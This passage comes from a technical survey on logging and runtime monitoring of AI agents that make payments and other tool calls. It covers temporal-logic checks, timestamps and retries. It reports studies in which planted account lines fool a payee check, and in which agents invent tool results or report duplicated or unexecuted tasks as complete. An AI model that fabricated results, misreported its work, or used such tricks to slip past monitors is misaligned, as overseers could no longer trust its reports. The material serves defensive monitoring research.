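A checker must also interpret the command. *CARE* (2026) describes one that lists about 250 command heads, the program names that shell commands begin with. It sorts them into nine risk classes, from read-only commands such as `ls` to destructive ones such as `mkfs`, which creates a new file system and can erase the old one. Commands with an unlisted head go into a tenth class, "unknown". The head alone does not always determine a command's risk. `find` normally searches for files but can also launch another program, and `docker` can start a container with or without special privileges. Seven additional classifiers therefore examine the options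 of commands like these.

Some properties of a command are much easier to check than its effect. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) tested a verifier on 9,930 commands for 482 installed programs. The verifier used the shell's parser to check the syntax and then checked that the program existed. These two checks rejected none of the 1,986 valid commands and caught half of the faulty ones. But a well-formed command for an existing program may still delete the wrong file. The results of these checks also depend on what is installed on the machine, so an auditor who repeats them later needs a record of the environment.

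A shell causes two more problems for the payments agent. First, one command can make two payments, the second only if the first succeeds, so a single tool call may contain one event or two. Second, a command that submits the file `order.json` to the bank doesn't include the payee or the amount, which are in the file, so recording the full command would not be enough to check Requirement A. The log would need the file's contents when it was submitted, or an entry from the bank's server for each order it received.

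The same problem arises with browsers, since a click at a pair of screen coordinates can't be interpreted without the page that was displayed. With a code interpreter, the program text may not show how many times a loop ran. For actions that matter, it is usually simpler to give the agent a dedicated tool like `send_payment` and block the general tool from doing the same thing.

### Replaying recorded attacks

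Kekatos and colleagues measured how well a monitor can check temporal requirements using only the kind of each action. They took recorded runs from three existing benchmarks instead of running agents, translated the tool calls into typed events, and checked the events against temporal formulas. The benchmarks were AgentDojo; STAC, which contains 483 attacks, each a chain of individually harmless calls followed by a harmful one; and R-Judge, which contains 571 agent records labeled safe or unsafe. They checked the STAC runs with MonPoly, an existing monitor for metric first-order temporal logic.

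They wrote five generic obligations, each requiring an earlier approval for one class of risky action. At this stage the translation dropped all arguments. The table gives the results for AgentDojo. A run counts as flagged if the obligation fails at any point in the run.

| Class of action | Some of the keywords | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1: destructive | delete, cancel, purge | 15.9% | 4.1% |
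| O2: removing protections | disable, unlock | 0% | 0% |
| O3: financial | send_money, transfer, book_ | 26.8% | 13.0% |
| O4: sending data out | send_email, share, upload | 27.9% | 10.6% |
| O5: changing devices or settings | set_, update_, execute | 16.2% | 6.5% |
| Any of the five | | 70.1% | 29.3% |

Together, the obligations flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks and 36 of 123 benign runs. The benign sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of benign runs flagged is 22.0% to 37.8%.

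These figures are little help in evaluating temporal logic, because AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals and every risky action therefore counts as a violation. Kekatos and colleagues point out that a list of forbidden keywords would give the same verdicts. The figures measure how well the type of action separates attacks from ordinary work, and in some settings it barely separates them. In the banking suite, the five obligations flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of benign runs, because the agent's job is to make payments. In the travel suite, they flagged only 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of benign runs.

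In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, an obligation failed before the final harmful call. These early warnings could help prevent attacks, but some may have been false alarms, because the monitor cannot distinguish an early step of an attack from a legitimate action of a risky type.

On STAC, the monitor flagged the harmful last step in 347 of 483 chains (71.8%). STAC has no benign runs, so it can't provide a false-alarm rate. Most of the 136 missed chains end in actions that none of the five classes covers, such as editing a spam rule or changing a calendar. On R-Judge, the obligations flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records are harmful because of the content of a text, such as bad advice, which a log of action types doesn't include.

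The detailed AgentDojo results come from recordings of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They show what a monitor can detect from such logs, but they don't measure how often the attacks succeed against current models. The monitor's detection rate also varies with the recorded model. Across 22 sets of recordings without defenses, the obligations flagged between 48.4% and 91.7% of successful attacks.

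### Adding the payee

In the banking suite, Kekatos and colleagues then replaced the financial obligation O3 with a rule that uses one argument, the payee. The new rule flags a transfer only if the payee has not appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in the account data. It therefore allows some transfers that O3 flagged, because they went to accounts already in the transaction history.

With the new rule, the share of benign runs flagged fell from 44.0% to 24.0%, and the share of successful attacks flagged fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. These rates are for one obligation, so the initial 44.0% is lower than the 79.2% of benign runs that all five obligations flagged together. The new rule no longer flags attacks that send money to an account already in the history.

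False alarms fell from 11 to 6, but there were only 25 benign banking runs, and the 95% intervals for the false-alarm rate overlap widely (26.7% to 62.9% before, 11.5% to 43.4% after). A similar rule for email recipients in the workspace suite reduced the number of benign runs flagged from 7 to 5 out of 46.

To get a larger sample, the researchers pooled 700 benign banking runs from 28 sets of recordings. The new rule cleared 75 runs (about 11%) that the old one had flagged and flagged no additional ones. They report a p-value of $5.3\times10^{-23}$, but this overstates the evidence. The new rule flags a subset of the transfers that the old one flags, so it could not have added a false alarm whatever the data. The 700 runs also appear to be the same 25 tasks repeated with different models or defenses, so they aren't independent. The share of runs cleared is better evidence, as is the fact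 that the flagged share fell for 20 of 22 models and rose for none.

The experiment supports recording payees, but it doesn't test Requirement A, because it checks whether the account was familiar, not whether anyone approved the payment. That is closer to Requirement F. The result also depends on the account history being genuine, since an attacker who can plant text in it can make a new account look familiar.

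### From calls to predicates

Formulas refer to predicates such as $\mathit{pay}$ and $\mathit{approve}$, while a raw log contains calls such as `send_money`. Checking a formula against the log therefore requires a mapping from calls to predicates, and an error in that mapping has the same effect as a false log entry.

Kekatos and colleagues assigned a tool to a class if the tool's name contained one of the class's keywords. They compared these classes with labels they had assigned by hand to 54 tool names. The keywords found 84% of the classes assigned by hand (recall), and 90% of the classes assigned by keyword were correct (precision).

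One bad keyword can do more harm than those averages show. The original list of approval keywords contained "ack", for "acknowledge", which is also part of "slack", so `invite_user_to_slack` and `remove_user_from_slack` counted as approvals. Each of these 595 calls suppressed every later violation in its run. Another keyword, "transaction", turned lookups of past transactions into financial actions. The researchers corrected both errors after seeing the first results, and they report both sets of figures. Detection rose from 61.6% to 70.1%, and the benign rate fell from 31.7% to 29.3%.

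Misclassifying a harmless call as risky produces a false alarm that somebody will probably notice, but misclassifying it as an approval hides violations for the rest of the run. A designer with limited time should therefore check the approval predicates first. Requiring the approval to match the payee and amount also limits the damage, because a call that adds someone to a chat channel has neither.

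More accurate labels did not make the generic obligations more useful. Using the hand-assigned classes for those 54 tools raised detection to 79.9%, but it also raised the share of benign runs flagged to 43.9%. The corrected labels identified more risky actions, and many of those were part of legitimate work.

A log should keep each call's original tool name and arguments, or protected versions of them, alongside any class assigned to the call. If AgentDojo had stored only "approval" for the Slack calls, nobody could have found or repaired the error afterwards.

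AgentLTL uses exact tool names and arguments instead of keywords. For example, its predicate `CalledWith` is true if some call to a given tool includes the specified arguments. However, as Elkoussy and Perez define them, the argument predicates test whether a matching call occurs anywhere in the log, while the built-in ordering predicates compare only tool names. Requirement A depends on both arguments and order, so a developer would have to write a custom predicate for it, which AgentLTL permits.

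Requirement A fits more directly into MENTOR, Anand and colleagues' system. For each predicate, the specification names a tool and gives a condition on the call's arguments and, where needed, its result. A predicate can refer to a particular entity, such as a route or a payee–amount pair, and the logic includes an operator for past events. But the condition must explicitly require the arguments to match that entity. If a developer leaves this out for $\mathit{approve}$, an approval for Brandt will also count as one for Acme, even though the log records the payee correctly.

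MENTOR also has to interpret free text, such as a tool result in ordinary prose, so it uses a second language model to assign the text one label from a short list. In one test domain, a Qwen3 agent completed 80% of tasks in all three attempts when GPT-4.1 was the labeler, but between 2% and 7% with five open models that weren't specially trained for labeling. In a retail domain, the choice of labeler made little difference. A log that contains such labels should also keep the original text so that an auditor can check them.

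### Comparisons on hashed arguments

Arguments often contain private data. A keyed hash can protect them by using a secret key to turn each value into a fixed-length code. With the same key, identical values always give the same code, and different values almost never do. The key is necessary because anyone with a list of supplier names could otherwise hash each one and look for matches.

The monitor can still check whether two hashed values are equal, as with the payee codes in the earlier example, but it can no longer make most other comparisons.

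| Comparison | Example | On hashed values |
|---|---|---|
| Equality between entries | The payment and the approval have the same payee | Works |
| Membership of a known list | The payee is not on the block list | Works if the key holder hashes the list |
| Counting equal values | At most three payments go to one payee | Works |
| Order and ranges | The payment is no larger than the approved amount | Fails |
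| Arithmetic | Payments to Acme total less than 10,000 euros | Fails |
| Substrings and prefixes | The payment method contains "gift_card" | Fails |

All six requirements on the payments agent compare arguments only for equality, so hashing the payees, amounts, account numbers and identifiers does not affect their verdicts. A small policy change, such as allowing the agent to pay less than the approved amount, can make hashed amounts unusable. The monitor would then have to compare 480 with 500, for example, and it can't determine from their hashes which is larger.

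The last row comes from a refund rule that Kamath and colleagues check. The agent may send a refund to the original payment method or to a gift card, and the rule recognizes a gift card by the text "gift_card" in its identifier. If identifiers are hashed, a monitor can still confirm a refund to the original method, but it can't tell whether any other refund went to a gift card. The log writer could add a field for the type of payment method, or record whether an amount exceeds a threshold. The check then depends on the writer computing these fields correctly, and an auditor can't apply a new threshold to old entries.

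Any clean-up of the values must happen before hashing. MENTOR removes surrounding spaces and ignores capitalization when it compares entities, so "Acme" and "acme " match, but hashes of the original strings would differ. The clean-up also has to suit the field, because some file systems treat `Report` and `report` as different files.

The components that write the two entries must also use the same key. If the approval service and the payment server use different keys, or the key changes between an approval and its payment, the same payee gets two different hashes. A monitor that treats them as two payees will falsely report a violation of Requirement A. Recording a key identifier with each hash lets the monitor detect that the hashes are not comparable and return an inconclusive verdict.

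## Recording what the environment answered

A call's name and arguments show what the agent asked for. Requirement D also depends on whether a payment went through, and Requirement F depends on what an earlier lookup returned, so the log must also record the tools' responses.

### Four events behind one tool call

An entry that reads `send_payment(Acme, 500)` could stand for any of four events.

| Event | Where the evidence is | What can go wrong next |
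|---|---|---|
| The model proposed the payment | The model's output | The software blocks the call, changes an argument or ends the run |
| The software sent the order | The software's record of outgoing requests | The network loses or delays the order |
| The bank reported success | The response | The bank executed the order twice |
| The bank moved the money | The bank's record of transfers | |

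The bank can also move the money without reporting success, for example when its response gets lost.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) shows why a log should record proposed calls separately from sent ones. In one experiment, the software intercepted an agent's first call and replaced one argument with a valid but wrong value, such as Manchester instead of London. The logs kept both versions. In 286 cases, a model that had solved a task without the change failed it with the change. In 157 of these, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument, although its original argument had been correct in 152 of the 157. An auditor with a log of only the proposed calls would have seen a correct call followed by a wrong answer and blamed the model.

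In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) recorded every database change as a separate event in 2,160 runs of the airline and retail tasks in tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Human annotators confirmed 11 runs in which the agent made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation the customer had no right to cancel. A language model that judged the transcripts passed 10 or 11 of these runs, depending on what else it could read, and a stronger model passed six. With the policy document, the stronger model flagged all 11 but also failed most of the correct runs. A simple rule flagged all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred. The rule had an advantage because the benchmark's answer key lists which tasks call for a change. On a live system, a requirement such as A or C would have to supply that information.

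### A payment that times out

Suppose the agent orders payment 17, a transfer of 500 euros to Acme, and the call times out. The agent checks the list of recent transfers, finds nothing, and orders the transfer again as payment 18. The bank confirms payment 18. The run ends without the agent telling the user about payment 17.

Under Requirement D, the agent must report every failed payment, so the verdict depends on whether payment 17 failed. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on simulated services with controlled faults and a hidden record of what each service had done. A timeout looked the same to the agent in the following three cases.

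| What happened to payment 17 | Transfers to Acme | Requirement D |
|---|---|---|
| The bank never executed it | 1 | violated |
| The bank executed it, but the response got lost | 2 | satisfied |
| The order was delayed, and the bank executed it after the agent's check | 2 | satisfied |

If the list of transfers lags behind the bank's actual records, all three cases can leave the same log, and Requirement D is inconclusive. The runs that satisfy it are the ones in which the company paid twice. The formula is working as intended, since Requirement D only prohibits unreported failures. Requirement A doesn't rule out double payments either. To catch them, a company needs another rule, such as at most one transfer per order, and has to check it against transfers instead of calls.

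There are two ways to settle Requirement D without finding out what the bank did. The agent could tell the user about payment 17 after the timeout. In every consistent run, the payment would then either have succeeded or have failed before the message, as long as the bank can't reject a delayed order after the message. The company could also define $\mathit{fail}(x)$ as "no confirmation arrived for $x$", which the monitor can read from the response. Users would then receive some messages about payments that went through, which seems acceptable if the message says that the outcome is unknown.

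### Why checking the list of transfers is not enough

Li proves that an agent cannot always resolve a timeout by checking. Suppose the order times out at time $t_0$, and a read shows only transfers at least $\lambda$ old. If the bank executes the order at $t_0+\delta$, every read before $t_0+\delta+\lambda$ gives the same result as if the order had been lost. An agent that always completes the task within time $T$ when the order was lost must send the order again by $t_0+T$. If $\delta$ is longer than $T+\lambda$, everything the agent has seen by then is the same as if the order had been lost, so it sends the order again and Acme gets paid twice.

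If the maximum delay $\Delta$ is known and a read at $t_0+\Delta+\lambda$ or later finds no transfer, the bank never executed the order. Li notes that few services document such a maximum. The agent must decide within minutes, but an auditor can read the bank's records a week later. The agent's log may therefore leave the outcome of the timed-out call unresolved until a later entry, taken from the bank's records, supplies it.

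This matters for current models too. In Li's tests, six frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, caused a duplicate in only 0.5% of runs where the service had acted but its response was lost, compared with 56% of runs where the original request was still on its way. All 123 runs in which an agent waited at least a minute before resending the request ended in a duplicate. Almost all of these agents had waited for the list's documented lag, counting from the error, but that lag only starts once the service executes the request. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of all runs with a duplicate, so an agent's final report is poor evidence of what it did to the environment.

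### Retries and idempotency keys

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, state when an agent may retry. Let $a$ be the proposed retry, $o$ what the agent has observed, $c$ the service's documented guarantees, and $W(o,c)$ the set of possible situations that fit both. The retry is justified if

$$\mathrm{ProtectedReplay}(a,c)\;\lor\;\forall w\in W(o,c)\,[\mathrm{Terminal}(w)\land\mathrm{EffectFree}(w)].$$

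The second condition requires that, in every situation that fits the evidence, the original attempt has ended and had no effect. It has the same form as the definition of a conclusive verdict, with $W(o,c)$ in place of the consistent runs. If no situation fits, the agent must treat this as a contradiction, not as permission to retry.

To check this condition, a monitor needs a record of which kind of read the agent made. In the simulator that Liu and colleagues built, an ordinary search that returns `not_found` is consistent with all three cases in the table above. An authoritative lookup covers pending orders and returns `NOT_EXECUTED` only after an order has ended without effect. If a log entry contains only "checked, not found" and doesn't name the endpoint, the two kinds of read can't be distinguished.

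The first condition, $\mathrm{ProtectedReplay}$, concerns idempotency keys, which are codes that the client attaches to orders. The server executes at most one order per key and returns the original result for any repeats. The following table, adapted from Liu and colleagues, shows how many transfers result from each choice.

| The agent's choice | Order never executed | Order delayed | Order executed, not yet visible |
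|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a different key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| No retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the same key on both calls, payments 17 and 18 are two attempts at one payment. The variable $x$ in Requirement D should then range over keys, not calls. The bank has confirmed the payment, so it did not fail, and we can check both Requirement D and the rule against double payments from the log. This relies on the server honoring its keys and the log recording the key for every attempt.

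A log needs to record more than whether the retry had a key. In Li's tests, none of the 432 delayed requests that agents repeated with the original key led to a duplicate. Of the 56 cases in which the first attempt had no key, 68% led to a duplicate. In two more cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, once by adding "retry1" to the old one, and both led to duplicates.

Keys also expire. The service Liu and colleagues describe keeps them for 24 hours and requires the repeated order to have the same content. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key as a hash of the agent's identity, the type of action, the content and a time interval. If the software recomputes the key at the retry instead of storing it, and the retry falls into the next interval, the key changes and no longer prevents a duplicate. If the log entries for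 both attempts include the key, the monitor can detect the change by comparing them.

### What each response field settles

For the payments agent, the fields of a response contribute the following.

| Field | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Success status | The payment did not fail | Whether the bank executed it twice |
| Rejection, such as "invalid argument" | The payment failed, if the bank checks before executing | |
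| Timeout or general server error | Only that no confirmation arrived | Whether the bank moved the money |
| Transfer identifier | Which transfer in the bank's records belongs to this call | Whether there is a second transfer |
| Account balance before and after | How much money left the account | Which payment caused the change |

A payment can be made twice even when the call returns a success status, because a network can deliver one request twice. The agent sees no error, so it has no reason to check. Frontier models caused duplicates in 74% of Li's runs with this fault, and only a key sent in advance can prevent them.

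The two balances help when the bank can't say what happened to a particular order. If the account held 10,000 euros before payment 17 and 9,000 after payment 18, the bank probably executed both. But the balance would also be 9,000 if the bank had executed only one of them and a payment of 500 to Brandt in the meantime, and the reported balance may not include the latest transfer yet. The bank's full record of transfers settles the question if it is read once no order can still be on its way and each transfer carries the identifier or key of the order that caused it.

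### Where a value came from

Responses also supply values for later calls, such as the account number in Requirement F. To trace that number to a vendor lookup, the monitor needs the call's identifier, the tool used, the payee looked up, and the response field that held the number. If the log keeps complete responses with call identifiers, the monitor can find the matching response itself. Otherwise, the payment entry needs a provenance field that points to that response.

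A pointer written by the model is only a claim, so the monitor should still check that the response contains the number. The provenance framework in *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has an attribute for how such records are produced. It also separates influence from support, since a tool's output can lead to a decision without justifying it. For example, an email from Acme may prompt the agent to make a payment, and Requirement F allows this as long as the register supports the account number.

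Kekatos and colleagues tested how easily an attacker can fake this support. Their payee rule, the simple check in the table below, treats an account as familiar if its number followed a label such as "recipient:" or "sender:" earlier in the run. To each of the 403 recorded banking runs in which this check had flagged a successful attack, they added one line with the attacker's account number, placed in text the agent could read. They did the same with email addresses in 203 runs from the workspace suite. They did not rerun any agent, so the experiment tests whether the line misleads the monitor, not a model. The table gives the share of flagged runs that then passed.

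| Form of the planted line | Banking, simple check | Workspace, simple check | Both suites, lookup-bound check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled like a directory entry | 94.0% | 99.0% | 0% |
| The same, in a quoted or forwarded message | 94.0% | 99.0% | 0% |
| Mentioned in ordinary prose | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Number or address in a different format | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros for ordinary prose and different formats show only that the simple check's search pattern doesn't match such text, not that the check is robust.

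The workspace check already trusted only tool results, but 99% of the runs still passed because the planted line looked like a tool result. Kekatos and colleagues therefore accept a value only if it comes from the response to a lookup that the agent had issued. The planted line was not a response to any such lookup, and the share of runs that passed fell to 0%. On the original recordings, the stricter check flagged exactly as many successful attacks and benign runs as the simple one. The stricter check's formula requires the result to be the event right after the lookup. If an agent sends several lookups at once, the log needs call identifiers to match each result to its lookup, as in Requirement F.

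The result covers one family of attacks, and the zero follows almost directly from the rule. Kekatos and colleagues say that the check offers no protection if an attacker can forge a matching lookup or take over the tool that answers. An attacker might also place text inside a genuine response, such as in the description of a past transaction. So "lookup" in Requirement F has to mean `lookup_vendor` and not `read_inbox`, although both return answers to the agent's calls. The monitor should also compare the payment with the response's account-number field rather than search the whole text.

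Kekatos and colleagues suggest further conditions that would make an attack harder, such as trusting only contacts that existed before the session began and requiring explicit confirmation for a new payee. They could not test either because the recordings lack the necessary fields.

### Schemas that differ only under attack

Without planted lines, the two checks gave the same results on every measure in the study. Someone comparing them on ordinary recordings would conclude that linking each answer to its call adds nothing, and might drop the call identifier to save space.

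The definition of a sufficient schema explains this, because it depends on the set $\mathcal{R}$ of runs that the system could produce. Suppose the agent looks up Acme, and the log then shows two tool results without call identifiers, one with account number 111 and one with 222. The agent pays 222. In one run, 222 came from the register and an attacker planted 111. In another, 111 came from the register and the attacker planted 222. Both runs leave the same log, but only the first satisfies Requirement F. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains no runs with planted results, this pair does not exist and the poorer schema may be sufficient. A designer comparing schemas therefore needs test runs in which someone attacks the content of the log, as well as runs in which someone attacks the agent.

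### Results that no tool returned

Sometimes the false content comes from the agent. Gurram examined 13 models and found that they reported a tool's result without executing any call in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. These are minimum rates, because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge found.

In most of these cases, the model proposed a call that the software never sent. Proprietary models made no tool call in 469 runs, and in 462 of them a single output contained both a proposed action and a final answer. The software accepted the answer and ended the run before carrying out the action. One of the open models, Qwen2.5-14B, made tool calls in 61% of runs with this software but in 93.5% through its native function-calling interface. The rates therefore describe particular software combined with older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini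 2.0 Flash, and probably don't apply to current agents.

A log of executed calls and responses exposes such answers immediately. If an agent reports the temperature in Mumbai and the log contains no weather call, the number has no source. When Gurram scored Gemini 2.0 Flash by searching its answers for words from a reference text, the model seemed to solve 63.4% of tasks. A program that checked the same runs against the executed calls and recorded responses gave a figure of 5.6%. For 12,673 of the 33,583 runs, only the final answer and the number of steps remained, so the program could check only the values in the answer. On 1,040 runs that it scored both ways, it accepted 49.4% from the answer alone and 41.5% with the full log.

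Agents also invent results after a call that did run. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with tools that never returned a usable value. A response counted as dishonest if it stated a value anyway or gave a false reason for refusing. When the tool's status was "error", the model gave no dishonest responses under the main prompt. When the status was "ok" but the value was missing or unusable, the rate of dishonest responses depended on the type of failure and reached 45.3% for values replaced by "[REDACTED]". A log that kept only the status would show a successful call in the cases where the model was most likely to make something up. The log therefore also needs to keep the content of the tool's response, or at least record whether the expected field held a valid value.

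Sethi and colleagues also found that telling the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" for the retrieval before answering reduced the overall rate of dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.87%. The flag was accurate in over 99% of the cases where the model gave one. It could be a useful field to add to a log, but an auditor should check it against the environment's response because it comes from the model.

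Recorded responses are less helpful when the agent received only part of the data and treated it as complete. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that a monitor misses most fabrications based on truncated data, because they are consistent with what the agent received. DeepSeek fabricated least overall but still did so in 27.2% of runs where the tool returned partial data. If the tool returns the total number of records and the log keeps it, a monitor can at least detect that the agent based its answer on an incomplete list.

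An agent may also receive the right value and save a different one. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that retrieved account data showing $1,832.48 of Amazon spending and then wrote $1,147 in the user's report. A checker needs both the saved report and the log of responses to find this error, because each contains only one of the two numbers.

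All these comparisons need the full response, not a summary. Im tested safeguards that decided whether to approve each database change after reading a summary of the evidence. The summary left out the status of the order and whether the customer had proved their identity, and the safeguards rejected valid requests. If the software shortens a response before the model reads it, the log should keep both versions, so that an auditor can see what was left out and doesn't accuse the agent of ignoring a value it never saw.

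For the payments agent, logging complete lookup responses is enough to catch an invented account number. No response from the register contains that number, so the payment violates Requirement F as soon as it happens. If the register returns an outdated number, the payment satisfies Requirement F but still goes to the wrong account.

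## Recording time and order

Requirement A depends only on whether an approval came before a payment, so a log with its entries in the right order is enough to check it, even if the log records no times. Such a log is also enough to check Requirements C, E and F, and to check D once the run has ended. Requirement B also depends on how much time passed between the two events.

Kekatos and colleagues prepared recorded attacks for their monitor differently depending on the obligation. For obligations that accept an approval at any earlier point, they numbered the events and dropped every step that matched none of their classes, because such a step can't affect whether an approval came earlier. They kept the actual times for obligations with a time window.

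An auditor can still check Requirement B in some runs using a log that records only order. A payment with no earlier approval violates the requirement regardless of timing. If the auditor knows that no run lasts longer than an hour, they can also conclude that every earlier approval is recent enough, so Requirements A and B always get the same verdict.

Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs, with times in whole hours, to test timed policies because the benchmarks they studied have no timestamps. Besides the 24-hour consent rule described earlier, they tested a rule allowing at most two actuations of a device (commands that make it do something) within six hours. The monitor reported a violation for actuations at hours 0, 2 and 5, but none for those at hours 30, 33 and 40, because no six-hour window contains all three. Another rule requires each command to have an authorization at most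 eight hours old. An authorization at hour 0 covered a command at hour 6 but not one at hour 40, and a new authorization at hour 44 covered a command at hour 48. In a 20-event log of a smart building, the monitor flagged all six violations and none of the seven compliant actions. In one violation, a compressor started four hours after a damper opened, although the rule allowed only three.

These tests show that the same action can pass or fail depending on elapsed time alone, but they don't measure how often agents break such rules. They also don't cover gaps less than an hour from the limit. If software rounds times down to the hour, the actual gap behind a recorded 24 hours can be anything between 23 and 25 hours, so the check of Requirement B is inconclusive.

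### Four times for one call

A log could record at least four timestamps for a tool call: when the model proposed the call, when the software started it, when it finished, and when the software wrote the log entry. Suppose an approver approves a payment at 09:00 on Monday, and the agent makes the payment on Tuesday morning.

| Time used for the payment | Tuesday | Age of the approval | Requirement B |
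|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 08:58 | 23:58 | satisfied |
| Started | 09:01 | 24:01 | violated |
| Finished | 09:02 | 24:02 | violated |
| Written to the log | 09:10 | 24:10 | violated |

The requirement therefore has to specify which time counts. The start time seems best for Requirement B, because it is the last moment when the software could have held back the payment.

Checking requirement C may require both the start and finish times of a tool call. Suppose the software sends a payment order at 10:00:01, the administrator revokes the permission at 10:00:03, and the bank's confirmation arrives at 10:00:06. If the payment counts as happening when the software sends the order, the run complies. If it counts as happening when the bank moves the money, the verdict is inconclusive, because the bank could have moved it before or after the administrator revoked the permission.

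The time of writing is the least useful of the four, but some logs contain no other time. Suppose the software wrote the approval entry at 09:15 on Monday, 15 minutes late, and the payment entry nine minutes late. The gap between the two write times is then 23:55, six minutes shorter than the true 24:01, and the payment seems to comply. If both entries had been equally late, the gap would have been correct. Fränzle, Grosen and colleagues note in *Monitoring Real-Time Systems under Parametric Delay* that checking an observed trace directly is faithful only if the monitor observes each action immediately and so can give it an exact time.

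### Two clocks that disagree

The approval and the payment often get their times from different machines. Suppose the approval server and the payment software stamp the two events 23 hours and 58 minutes apart, and each clock may be up to three minutes fast or slow. If the approval clock is three minutes slow and the payment clock three minutes fast, the true gap is 23 hours and 52 minutes. In the opposite case, it is 24 hours and 4 minutes. The true gap could be anywhere in that range, so the check of Requirement B is inconclusive.

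In general, let $g$ be the recorded gap and $\varepsilon$ the largest error of either clock. The true gap $d$ then satisfies

$$g-2\varepsilon \;\le\; d \;\le\; g+2\varepsilon.$$

If there is only one approval for this payee and amount, Requirement B holds exactly when the approval came first and $d$ is at most 24 hours. The check is conclusive when every possible value of $d$ gives the same verdict. With $\varepsilon$ at three minutes, this gives the following ranges.

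| Recorded gap | Requirement B | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below −6 minutes | violated | The approval came after the payment |
| −6 to 6 minutes | inconclusive | Either event may have come first |
| Above 6 minutes, up to 23:54 | satisfied | |
| Above 23:54, up to 24:06 | inconclusive | The approval may or may not have expired |
| Above 24:06 | violated | The approval had expired |

The range around zero also affects Requirement A. If the agent pays two minutes after the approval and these two clocks are the only evidence of order, a checker cannot confirm from the log that the approval came first. Agents usually act on an approval quickly, so uncertainty about the order may cause more inconclusive verdicts than uncertainty about the 24-hour limit.

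Each inconclusive range is $4\varepsilon$ wide. If the machines synchronize their clocks to within ten milliseconds, each range shrinks from 12 minutes to 40 milliseconds. The log should state the error bound, since the auditor can't calculate these ranges without it. A company can also avoid the upper range by blocking any payment whose recorded gap exceeds 23:54, though this will sometimes block a payment that complied.

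### What a shared clock changes

If one clock stamps both events and is wrong by the same amount each time, the error cancels out. The true gap is then 23:58 and the payment complies, even if the clock is three minutes fast. The error doesn't fully cancel if it changes between the two events. If the clock gains or loses at most ten seconds a day, the true gap is between 23:57:50 and 23:58:10, so the payment still complies. But if someone corrects the clock overnight, its error could change by up to six minutes, so the log should record corrections.

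The approver and the agent rarely share a clock, but the agent's software can often work out an approval's age using only its own clock. Suppose that, by this clock, the software sent the approval request at 09:00:00 on Monday, received the answer at 09:00:40, and started the payment at 08:58:00 on Tuesday. The approver must have decided between the request and the answer, so the approval was between 23:57:20 and 23:58:00 old when the payment started. Requirement B is satisfied if the software's clock is steady, even if the approval server's clock is wrong. This works less well with a human approver who takes five hours to answer, because the approval's age is then uncertain by five hours.

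### Monitoring with imprecise timestamps

Most timed monitors assume that timestamps are accurate. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2014) point out in *On Real-Time Monitoring* that it is therefore unclear whether the monitors' verdicts are correct when clocks are imprecise. They identify classes of formulas for which existing monitors still give correct verdicts.

For other formulas, the monitor can replace each timestamp with an interval. *Distributed Monitoring of Timed Properties* (Henry, Jéron and colleagues, 2024) models a system whose components have separate clocks, each within $\varepsilon$ of a reference clock. An event stamped $t$ may have happened at any time in $[t-\varepsilon,\,t+\varepsilon]$. Events on one component keep their recorded order, but events on different components may have happened in either order if their stamps are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. The monitor considers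 every sequence of events that fits these conditions. These sequences correspond to the consistent runs used here.

For events stamped by the same clock, this model preserves only their order and still gives each event its own interval. With $\varepsilon$ at three minutes, it would leave the 23:58 gap inconclusive even for a single clock. To use the fact that a constant error cancels out, the auditor has to add an assumption about how fast the clock's error can change.

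*Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022) also handles timestamps of limited precision, and does so for a wider class of requirements than Henry and colleagues do. Its monitor represents the possible clock values as sets of inequalities, so it doesn't need to list individual runs.

*Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) uses a simpler test for time limits. A limit counts as met if every pair of times, one from each of two intervals, meets it, as missed if no pair does, and as unknown otherwise. The paper's intervals are periods for which the monitor may not have received all messages yet, but the same test gives the upper limits in the table above.

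A monitor that applies this test to each approval separately can fail to reach a verdict even when one is possible. Suppose someone approved the same payment twice, and the recorded gaps to the payment are 24 hours and two minutes for the older approval and three minutes for the newer one. With two clocks that are each off by up to three minutes, the older approval may have expired and the newer one may have come after the payment, so the test returns "unknown" for both. But if the difference between the clocks stays constant, the same correction applies to both gaps. If the true gaps are at least two minutes shorter than the recorded ones, the older approval was still valid. Otherwise, the newer approval came more than a minute before the payment. The run satisfies Requirement B in either case.

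### Parallel calls and several agents

Many agents can request several tool calls in one output, and the software may run them at the same time. The order of the calls in the output then doesn't show the order in which they took effect. AgentLTL gives every step a single position, which can impose an order on parallel calls that didn't exist. If the log records when each call started and finished, an auditor can order two calls when one finished before the other started, but not when they overlapped.

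When several components write log entries, such as multiple agents or an agent and an approval server, each can record the order of its own events but not how they fit between those of the others. Together, their entries give a partial order, which fixes the order of some pairs of events and leaves others open. A verdict on a temporal requirement is conclusive only if every ordering that fits the partial order gives the same result.

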